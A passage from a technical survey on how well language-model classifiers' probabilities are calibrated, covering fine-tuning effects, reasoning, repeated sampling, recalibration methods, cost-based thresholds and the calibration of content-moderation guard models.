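The theory allows any grouping of answers, so it also applies to a classifier with labels such as "Sports" and "Art". But it assumes that the test cases resemble the training text. A company's own rules for what counts as a complaint may appear nowhere in that text, and the five worked examples in a prompt can convey only part of them. The experiments tested only the top answer, so they don't show whether the probabilities of the other labels were calibrated.

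### Instruction tuning and label smoothing

Supervised fine-tuning sometimes worsened calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared open models with and without instruction tuning on MMLU and found that the tuned versions were overconfident. They found the same when they fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on a public instruction dataset.

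This conflicts less with the Mistral result than it seems to, because log loss encourages calibration only on data like the model's training data, and example answers to instructions differ from exam questions. Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on an upper bound for the error on unfamiliar data. The bound gets looser as a network's internal features become more alike, which earlier studies found happens during fine-tuning. But a loose upper bound only allows for a large error, so it can't establish what caused the overconfidence.

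Their remedy is label smoothing, which changes the target that the model learns to match. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. With $K$ possible tokens and a smoothing rate $\beta$, the target becomes

$$t_k = (1-\beta)\,y_k + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. With four options and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each of the others. A softmax can reach a probability of exactly 1 only if the correct logit is infinitely far above the rest, so ordinary training always rewards a larger gap. The smoothed target is reached at a gap of ln(0.925/0.025), or about 3.6, and training then penalises anything larger.

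Label smoothing reduced the calibration error of the fine-tuned models with almost no effect on accuracy. However, the smoothed loss is not minimized at the true frequencies. If an option is right 60% of the time, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.025 = 0.565, and if it is always right, at 0.925. Smoothing therefore offsets overconfidence by training the models toward underconfidence, and how well the two cancel depends on $\beta$.

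Smoothing clearly helped the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but it helped the versions with 3 billion and 1 billion much less. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models' having a large vocabulary but a small internal state, which limits how much probability they can concentrate on one token. Because such models can't become very overconfident, they have little to gain from smoothing.

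### The chat format

People normally use instruction-tuned models through a chat template, which marks text as the user's message or the assistant's reply. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this format causes the miscalibration. They gave MMLU questions to six base models with a plain prompt, and to the instruction-tuned versions with both the same plain prompt and the chat template. Every prompt ended with "Answer:" so that the letter came next. The table gives the ECE.

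| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Instruction tuning itself raised the average calibration error by 0.131, and the chat template added another 0.027. Both also improved accuracy, instruction tuning by 3.7 percentage points and the template by 1.1.

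In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B was right on 58% of the questions. Always claiming certainty would give it an ECE of 0.42, which is what it had, so its probabilities carried almost no warning of its mistakes. (The paper describes the measures as covering all four options. With 58% accuracy, however, Gemma's Brier score of 0.416 would then be impossible, so the figures probably refer to the top answer.)

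Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were in a given answer. They presented each of the four options once as the assistant's own reply and once as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the option appeared as the assistant's reply, by 16 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 points when measured by stated percentages, and 27 points when measured by phrases such as "high" or "very low". For GPT-5.2, the corresponding increases were 8, 11 and 22 points.

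Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% for the assistant's own answers, depending on the method, and from 135% to 243% for the user's answers. Asking about each option separately avoids normalising the scores together, but in a single-label task the scores can then be inconsistent with each other.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the difference an ownership bias and recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence. This is easy to do and reduced the calibration error on average with all three methods. That name may be too strong, because the wording of the prompts also differed. For percentages, for example, one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

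The open models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, but Cook and Song found the same problem in Gemma 4 31B, a newer model.

### What reasoning does to the probability

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose that 70% of a model's reasoning traces for a question lead to A and 30% lead to B, and that the model then writes the letter with a probability of 0.99. Whichever answer a user sees, the number beside it is 0.99. The probability that the model answers A is an average over the traces:

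$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ a reasoning trace and $a$ an answer. For A this gives 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01, or about 0.70.

Bahuguna (2026) measured this in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Qwen2.5 7B, an instruction-tuned model without special training in reasoning, wrote 64 chains of reasoning for each question. Bahuguna then compared the log-probability of the chosen letter with that of the next-best letter, focusing on answers that differed from the model's most common answer to the same question. On 69 questions held out for this test, the median difference for these minority answers was at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one, but the model was right only 34% of the time.

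The letter's probability was still weakly related to correctness across the whole benchmark. The difference in log-probability exceeded 10, or odds of about 22,000 to one, for 82% of the right answers and 76% of the wrong ones. Bahuguna found no such gap between right and wrong answers to the same question. A user who sees two conflicting answers therefore can't use their final probabilities to choose between them.

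Averaging the uncertainty over all tokens does not help either. The chains had about 600 tokens on average, and only one token in each was the answer, so the mean uncertainty mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 8B and 32B on five sets of mathematics and exam questions, with reasoning switched on and off. With the 8B model, correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones when reasoning was off, but lower log-probabilities when it was on. A threshold chosen in one mode could therefore select the wrong cases in the other.

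### Estimating confidence by repeated sampling

The probability of an answer over all reasoning traces is impossible to compute exactly because there are too many traces. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) estimates it in the usual way, by running the model several times and counting how often each answer appears. The runs must use the model's original probabilities, as with lists of labels. If the true probability of A is 0.70, the estimate from eight runs has a standard error of 0.16.

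Finding the most common answer can take fewer runs than estimating its probability. In *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), a theorem guarantees that the correct answer will win the vote with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

$$n \geq \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\Delta$ is the lead of the correct answer over its strongest rival. For a lead of 0.4, as between 0.70 and 0.30, 38 runs are enough for 95% certainty. For a lead of 0.1, it takes 600. If a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, additional runs only make the wrong result more certain.

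Repeated sampling thus measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and consistency can differ a great deal from correctness. Bahuguna grouped the GPQA questions by the share of the 64 runs that gave the most common answer:

| Share of runs with the most common answer | Right, Qwen2.5 7B | Right, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

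If confidence were calibrated, answers that at least three quarters of the runs agreed on would be right at least three quarters of the time. They were right about half the time for Qwen and less than a third of the time for Llama. The table shows how badly the method can fail, but not how it usually performs, because these are small models, the questions are very hard for them, and Llama's overall accuracy was barely above guessing.

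Reasoning can make wrong answers more consistent. Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, with the probability typically rising by 0.13. For Qwen3 32B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77. Reasoning also reduced the proportion of questions that models got right in fewer than half of eight runs, from 37% to 14% on average. With reasoning on, an answer that the runs agree on is therefore more often right, but when the model is wrong, disagreement between runs is less likely to reveal the error.

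Another option is to reword the question for each run. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, asked six paraphrases of a question once each instead of asking one version six times. They report better calibration, but they used AUROC, which measures how well the uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, not whether answers given in five of six runs are correct 83% of the time.

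### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in the coin-flip example, this reward favours putting all the probability on the most likely answer, so *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will cause overconfidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) cites several studies that found models trained this way to be systematically overconfident.

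A different reward can remove the incentive. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to state a confidence along with the answer and uses a proper scoring rule to judge it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes one such reward as

$$R = c - (p - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the stated confidence. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 earns 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while stating 1.0 earns 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The model also has no reason to prefer easy failures. With an honest confidence $q$, the expected reward is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, so a better answer always earns more.

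Training can apply the same principle to the probabilities of the labels. *Narrow Decision Models* describes how an open imitation of Jev, the commercial classifier, does this. The system picks a label at random according to its own probabilities and receives a reward of $c - p$, where $c$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the probability it gave that label. Suppose A is right 70% of the time and B the other 30%, but the system gives A 0.9. The average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for choosing A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for choosing B, so training shifts probability to B. At 0.7 and 0.3, both average rewards are zero and the probabilities stop shifting. When the correct label is known for every training case, as it usually is in classification, a developer can minimise log loss or the Brier score directly, without reinforcement learning.

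According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the makers of Jev and of Laya, an open system of the same type, both name calibration as a training goal. Jev's training method is not public. In Cook and Song's comparison, a small general-purpose Qwen model had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than Jev.

Confidence stated in words has weaknesses that a better reward cannot remove. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* points out that models tend to use only a few different numbers. Because the number is sampled as text, training also has to rely on a single reward for the whole output and cannot correct the number directly. The paper's method takes the confidence from a separate numerical output instead, and the paper reports that this gave the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compared on mathematics and programming.

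It is unclear whether reasoning improves stated confidence in models without such training. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence was generally somewhat better calibrated after answering than before, with the largest gains in mathematics. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found an exception in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose ECE on logic problems rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, while its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. GPT-5.4 was also poorly calibrated on logic, with an ECE of 0.483 before solving. Both models were better calibrated on trivia. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. After this training, confidence changed more favourably on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong.

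### Which interfaces return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read all of its probabilities. Commercial interfaces return only some of them, and the rules differ between models from the same company. OpenAI's developer reference lists an option to include log probabilities (logprobs) with the model's messages. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user confirms that GPT-4.1 nano can return the 20 most probable tokens.

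OpenAI's reasoning models do not return logprobs. According to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this has been true since o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. A 2026 thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message developers get when they request logprobs.

Developers can request logprobs from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 if they switch reasoning off. However, in January 2026, a developer who wanted a confidence for classification labels reported in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the model returned logprobs with plain-text answers but an empty list when the request required a fixed JSON structure. Many classifiers use such a structure to ensure that the answer is a valid label, so their developers may have to choose between guaranteed valid labels and logprobs. Forum reports like this can go out of date quickly, so it is advisable to send a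 test request to the exact model.

Google's guide to logprobs applies to Google's own interface for Gemini. According to a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's developer forum, Google's OpenAI-compatible interface does not support them. Companies that host open models set their own limits. In Bahuguna's experiment, for example, Together AI returned five alternatives per token, and in 261 of 12,672 answers these five included fewer than two of the four option letters. Bahuguna recorded a lower bound for the difference in those cases, because filling in a value would have understated the model's certainty.

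Being unable to see a reasoning model's token probabilities is not a great loss, since the final token's probability would nearly always be close to 1. Repeated sampling needs only the text of the answers, so it works with every interface, but the user pays for each reasoning trace. With Qwen3.5 9B, Bahuguna got no answers within a limit of 4,096 tokens, and answers in only 59% of attempts within 8,192.

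## Can miscalibrated scores be corrected and used to set thresholds?

Recalibration corrects each score using a function that a developer fits to cases with known labels. If headlines scored 0.95 for Sports are about sport 80% of the time, the function should change 0.95 to roughly 0.80. The common methods differ in how flexible the function is, and more flexible functions need more labelled cases.

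### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. Neither changes the ranking of the labels for a given input. Logprobs work as well as logits because the two differ only by an added constant. Baan and colleagues used this method when they divided RoBERTa's logits by a constant.

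Platt scaling corrects the score $s$ of a single label with a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. For a yes/no score, temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. In both methods, the developer chooses the parameter values that minimise log loss on the labelled cases.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected score never falls as the original score rises. It finds the function $f$ that minimises

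$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - f(s_i)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(s_i) \le f(s_j) \text{ whenever } s_i \le s_j,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the label applies to case $i$ and 0 otherwise. The solution is a staircase. It starts from the observed share at each score and merges neighbours that are in the wrong order. If 50% of 40 headlines scored 0.5 were about sport, but only 45% of 40 headlines scored 0.7, both groups would get 0.475.

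The table shows the results of all three methods on the invented Sports results for 1,000 headlines, with each headline given its bin's mean score. The best temperature is 1.17, and the best Platt values are $a = 0.73$ and $b = -0.56$.

| Original score | Share about sport | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
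| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE only from 0.030 to 0.028. Every score from 0.30 upwards is too high, but a temperature above 1 lowers only the scores above 0.5 and raises those below it. Platt scaling adds an offset that can lower all the scores, which reduces the ECE to 0.009. Isotonic regression reaches an ECE of exactly 0 because it copies the observed shares, including their noise. The share of 0.45 comes from 40 headlines and has a standard error of 0.08, so the correction would not be perfect on new headlines.

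### Labels that err in opposite directions

A single temperature also can't fully correct labels that are miscalibrated differently. Suppose Sports applies to 60% of the headlines for which it scores 0.8, and Art applies to 95% of those for which it scores 0.8. Correcting these scores would take a temperature of 3.4 for Sports and 0.47 for Art. A shared temperature gives both labels the same corrected score. If both labels have equally many such headlines, the best shared score is 0.775, which is 0.175 too high for Sports and 0.175 too low for Art.

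Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, found that the average probability from Jev, the commercial classifier, was too low in one setting and too high in another. On eight datasets with one yes/no question per text, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.465, while the correct answer was "yes" in 51.8% of cases. When they asked about many labels per text, the average was 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. They attribute the second result to Jev answering each question separately, without the information that only one or two of 28 emotions usually apply to a text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correct confidence in a label doesn't depend on whether anyone asks about the others. Jev may also apply the emotion labels more broadly than the annotators did.

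A separate Platt or isotonic fit for each label can correct such errors if there are enough labelled cases. *Label with Confidence* (Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan, 2024) measured how the number of cases affects this correction, using a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 12 yes/no product-classification tasks.

| Labelled examples from the task | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| None, uncorrected | 0.070 |
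| None, correction fitted on similar tasks | 0.068 |
| 20 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.038 |

Using 50 to 100 labels from the same task removed a large part of the error, while labels from other tasks, even similar ones, hardly helped. The figures slightly overstate the improvement because each is the best result among several ways of choosing examples and fitting the correction.

Rare labels require many more texts. To estimate a frequency near 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05, a developer needs 64 cases in that range of scores. In the Sports example, 6% of headlines score above 0.8, so finding 64 cases takes about 1,070 headlines. If only 0.5% of texts score that high, the number rises to 12,800. Each fully annotated text provides a case for every label, so the rarest labels determine the total. A compromise that needs fewer texts is to fit one slope for all labels and a separate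 offset for each, but estimating each offset still requires some positive cases.

When exactly one label is correct, a single temperature for the whole question can calibrate the scores well. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*AnyJev Technical Report*, 2026) fitted one on 100 to 500 labelled examples of the same question. On two tasks with 20 options, this reduced the average calibration error of eleven open models from 0.223 to 0.088 on one task and from 0.285 to 0.099 on the other. They had already corrected for the models' preferences for certain letters and positions, which made the answers more accurate but barely improved calibration.

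The required temperature can be very high. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, arrived at temperatures of 6.0 for multiple-choice questions and 7.2 for yes/no questions with Google's Gemma 4 31B. A temperature of 7.2 lowers a "yes" probability of 0.99 to 0.65.

### What a correction of the share cannot recover

All these methods compute the corrected score from the original one, so two inputs with the same score get the same correction. The best possible correction of a score $s$ for label $c$ is

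$$f^*(s) = P(Y_c = 1 \mid s_c = s),$$

which is the frequency of the label among all inputs with that score.

Suppose a model gives Sports 60% and Art 40% for each of 100 headlines. Both labels apply to 50 of them, and only Sports applies to the other 50. The best correction raises Sports from 60% to 100% and Art from 40% to 50%. Both scores are now perfectly calibrated, but the score for Art is the same for every headline, so an editor who uses it must add Art to all 100 or to none, and will be wrong about 50 either way.

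A different score might separate the two groups. If a yes/no question gave calibrated scores of 0.9 for 50 of these headlines and 0.1 for the rest, a threshold of 0.5 would produce only about 10 errors. Recalibrating the shares cannot separate the groups because it removes only the calibration term of the Brier score and adds no information about individual headlines. The correction also depends on how often the labels occur together. If both labels applied to 80 of the next 100 such headlines, the corrected score of 0.5 for Art would be 0.3 too low.

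Using all the shares together doesn't solve the problem, because the two kinds of headline can have the same full set of shares. To tell the two kinds apart, a developer needs other information, such as the answer to a separate question about each label.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) examines Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, three commercial systems that return a probability for each option on a list. In one example, the task is to choose every passage that supports the answer to whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Two of the ten passages are needed, one for each player's date of birth. Jev gave Rubin's passage a probability of 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07.

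Across three datasets, the systems ranked every correct option above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of the lists with several correct options. In 28% to 50% of those correctly ranked lists, at least one correct option had less than an equal share of the probability, which is 0.1 for a list of ten. The thresholds that most often selected exactly the right options were between 0.02 and 0.08, and they did so for only 34% to 64% of all lists. TypeSafe AI, the company behind Jev, uses a threshold of 0.25 in an example in its documentation.

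Munot also gave the systems lists of five identical copies of a correct option. Each copy should have received 0.2, but the gap between the highest and lowest copy averaged between 17 and 79 percentage points. In one list, GPT-6 Luna gave the first copy 0.82 and the other four an average of 0.045. To correct that list, an ordinary recalibration function would have to map both 0.82 and the four lower scores to 0.2.

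Separate yes/no questions remove the competition between options, but with the best threshold for each format, they selected exactly the right options less often than the lists did in eight of nine comparisons. One likely reason is that some judgements require comparing options. For example, it is hard to decide whether a passage about one tennis player supports an answer about two without seeing the other passage. The yes/no scores had overall calibration errors of 3 to 9 points, but these rose to 8 to 18 points when Munot left out scores below 0.1, most of which belonged to obviously wrong options.

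### A calibrator for unseen models and tasks

Fitting a separate correction for each model and task takes work. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) instead trained a single calibrator for use with new models and tasks. Their system, CalibFormer, uses the worked examples in a prompt as a small test set. The language model predicts each example's label from the examples before it, and the calibrator compares the prediction with the correct label.

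CalibFormer is a network with about 610,000 parameters. For each example, it receives the language model's two highest label probabilities and three facts about the previous example: whether the model's answer was right, what probability the model gave the correct label, and the squared error of that probability. CalibFormer uses this sequence to estimate the probability that the model's answer to the new input is right. A search then finds the temperature that gives the top label this probability. That temperature also determines the probabilities of the other labels.

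Dhar and colleagues trained it on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. The table shows the average ECE in percentage points when the prompts contained randomly chosen examples. They tested Gemini on only four of the tasks. The temperature column gives the better result from two ways of fitting a temperature to the same examples.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature | CalibFormer |
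|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Ordinary temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement, and CalibFormer adds a smaller but consistent gain. With only 5 to 15 examples per prompt, isotonic regression had an average error of 11.1 points, compared with 5.4 for CalibFormer. CalibFormer sometimes made good scores slightly worse. On one task, it raised Qwen's error from 4.9 to 5.4 points.

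"Universal" here covers only single-label tasks, because the calibrator predicts whether the top answer is right and the corrected probabilities still add up to one. The calibrator's estimate is also converted to a temperature, and with two labels, no positive temperature can bring the top label's probability below 0.5, even if the calibrator estimates that the label is right only 40% of the time. Using the estimate directly avoids this problem.

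### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a corrected score. *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) applies it to toxic comments that can have several labels at once, treating each label as a separate yes/no problem.

In a common version of the method, the developer takes labelled texts not used in training and records, for each one, one minus the probability that the model gave the correct value ("applies" or "does not apply"). With 99 such texts and an allowed error rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of these numbers. For a new text, the set contains every value for which one minus its probability is at or below the cut-off.

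If the cut-off is 0.7, a value needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be included in the set. A label scored 0.8 then gets the set "applies", while a label scored 0.6 gets both "applies" and "does not apply", so it remains undecided. If the cut-off is 0.3, a value needs at least 0.7, so the label scored 0.6 gets an empty set. Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry treat an empty set as an abstention by the system.

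The guarantee, known as marginal coverage, is that for each label $c$

$$P\bigl(Y_c \in \Gamma_c(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\Gamma_c(X)$ is the set for text $X$. It holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, provided that the new text and the calibration texts are exchangeable, as they are when someone draws them at random from the same source. The probability is an average over texts and over the choice of calibration texts.

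This guarantee is limited, especially for rare labels. If a label applies to 4% of texts, a system that always answers "does not apply" has 96% coverage and misses every positive case. Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry adjust their thresholds for label imbalance, and a developer who needs coverage among positive cases can calibrate on those cases separately. The guarantee for each label is also weaker when applied to all labels together. With ten labels and a 5% error rate for each, the probability of getting all ten right is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. Conformal prediction also does not turn token probabilities into label confidence, because a set that contains only "applies" does not mean that the label has a 95% probability of applying to that particular text.

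### Training for a better distribution

Developers can also train the model to produce better scores instead of correcting them afterwards. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models on requests such as generating one random number from a given distribution. One method trained the models to match the exact probability of every possible next token, and the other trained them on many random draws as example answers. Both reduced the distance between the models' samples and the requested distributions by a median factor of two to four, including on types of distribution absent from training. Some models became worse at arithmetic.

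The result shows that fine-tuning can make token probabilities match stated frequencies, but not that a model can accurately estimate how often Sports applies to headlines like the one it is labeling. Baldelli and colleagues themselves distinguish their goal from calibrating a model's uncertainty about facts.

Jev and its open imitations are trained directly for classification. TypeSafe calls its method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, according to *Jev CEO*, AI Engineer's profile of the company's head. To build open versions, Geuter and colleagues gave each option a letter and applied a softmax to the logits of those letters. They fine-tuned the models on 261,561 decisions, some with human annotators' vote shares as targets. Their main score averages accuracy above chance with a measure of calibration. Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 without fine-tuning and 89.0 with it, while Jev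 scored 80.1.

The evidence that training improves calibration is less consistent. Averaged over six public decision datasets, Gemma's ECE fell from 0.077 to 0.062 with training, but Qwen3.6 27B's rose from 0.052 to 0.064. Jev's was 0.066. The untrained models in this comparison already had fitted temperatures, which may have left little room for improvement. On six other multiple-choice benchmarks, Gemma's ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.035.

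The software that serves Geuter and colleagues' models moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. A probability shown as 0.801 may therefore have originally been 0.55, and all thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 lead to the same decisions.

In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) label the options with numbers instead of letters and divide each number's probability by the total for all the options. On 231 public test questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.057 without fine-tuning or temperature scaling. Fine-tuning changed this to 0.050 or 0.070, depending on the method. With so few questions, these differences may be noise. The ECE of a model with 0.6 billion parameters fell much more, from 0.278 to about 0.12. Training only on customer intents helped the smaller model but raised the larger one's ECE to 0.134, so calibration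 on the training task did not carry over to other decisions.

All these systems normalise probabilities jointly across the list of options, even when each option has its own "yes" logit. *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026), for example, describes a model that puts the "yes" logits of all the options through one softmax. Its training raises the correct option's logit relative to the others, but doesn't teach the model whether "yes" would be correct for each option on its own.

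Jev and similar systems also accept a separate yes/no question for each label, the format Tang and Chen used for X-ray findings. Separate questions remove the competition between labels but do not guarantee calibration. Jev, for example, produces too many "yes" answers on tasks with many labels.

### Thresholds from costs

Calibrated probabilities make it possible to derive a threshold without tuning. Suppose a moderator must decide whether to block a message that is unsafe with probability $p$. Blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is cheaper when

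$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Blocking a message with $p = 0.2$ has an expected loss of 0.8, while letting it through has an expected loss of 1.8.

The same reasoning can include human review. If review costs 0.3 on this scale and always gives the right answer, the moderator should let messages through below 0.3/9 = 0.033, block them above 0.7, and send the rest to a reviewer.

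The rule fails if the scores are miscalibrated near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and messages scored 0.2 are unsafe only 4% of the time. The rule blocks them, with an expected loss of 0.96 each, when letting them through would have an expected loss of 0.36. If there is only one threshold, errors elsewhere don't affect the decision. A message scored 0.9 would still be blocked if its score were corrected to 0.7.

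With enough labelled cases, a developer can skip calibration and try different thresholds, keeping the one with the lowest total cost or the highest F1. This uses only the ranking of the scores, since any strictly increasing correction leaves the same groupings available. Deußer and colleagues tuned a threshold for each label on 1,000 examples and then applied it to new texts:

| Task, with Jev | F1 at 0.5 | F1 with tuned thresholds |
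|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses in terms of service | 0.499 | 0.748 |
| 28 emotions | 0.243 | 0.353 |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| Void clauses in German contracts | 0.204 | 0.204 |

F1 is pooled over labels for the unfair clauses and averaged over labels for the emotions. The median threshold for the emotions was 0.86, above the usual 0.5, because Jev's scores were too high. For the German contracts, 0.5 was already the best threshold. Jev ranked void clauses above valid ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.784, and changing the threshold cannot improve that ranking. Tuning can also fit noise. After tuning, the F1 of Qwen3.8 27B on attempts to bypass safeguards fell from 0.743 to 0.726.

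A tuned threshold depends on how the developer weighted each kind of error, or on the measure they used to choose it. If a miss later counts twice as much, the developer has to tune the threshold again on labelled data, whereas calibrated scores would let them calculate the new one.

### Safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, are an obvious use for such thresholds, because missing a threat and wrongly blocking a message rarely do equal harm. Many write "safe" or "unsafe", or "yes" or "no", and software rescales the two tokens' probabilities to sum to one. Scoring individual categories of harm still requires a method such as the marginal probabilities for Llama Guard.

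In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that they were generally overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on user prompts, 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on another. When Llama Guard judged chatbot replies, its ECE ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% depending on which chatbot had written them. A correction that works for one source of text may therefore fail for another. Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling more useful for replies, and a correction based on content-free inputs more useful for prompts.

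Newer guard models have not clearly solved the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports these averages over seven benchmarks, with LLaDA-Guard as its own model:

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.687 |
| WildGuard | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.326 |

Llama Guard 4's log loss is worse than the 0.693 a classifier would get by always outputting 0.5. Its Brier score is still far better than that classifier's 0.25, so the poor log loss probably comes from a limited number of extremely confident errors. Such errors would be dangerous if a moderator automatically approved every message with a score very close to zero.

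A model with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can also make many errors that matter to a moderator. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose and guard models on seven benchmarks, each with about as many harmful texts as harmless ones. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful texts. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts.

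Fitting one temperature for each general-purpose model reduced its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This changed no decisions, because with two answers a temperature never moves a score across 0.5. Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless texts at that threshold, but with less confidence. To change the decisions, a moderator has to move the threshold or use a correction with an offset, such as Platt scaling. The dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated, but several missed more of the harmful texts that fell outside their documented coverage.

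Even scores that are perfectly calibrated on such a benchmark need adjusting before use, because harmful texts are usually much rarer in practice. If the proportion of harmful texts changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, but harmful and harmless texts otherwise look the same as before, the odds change as follows:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

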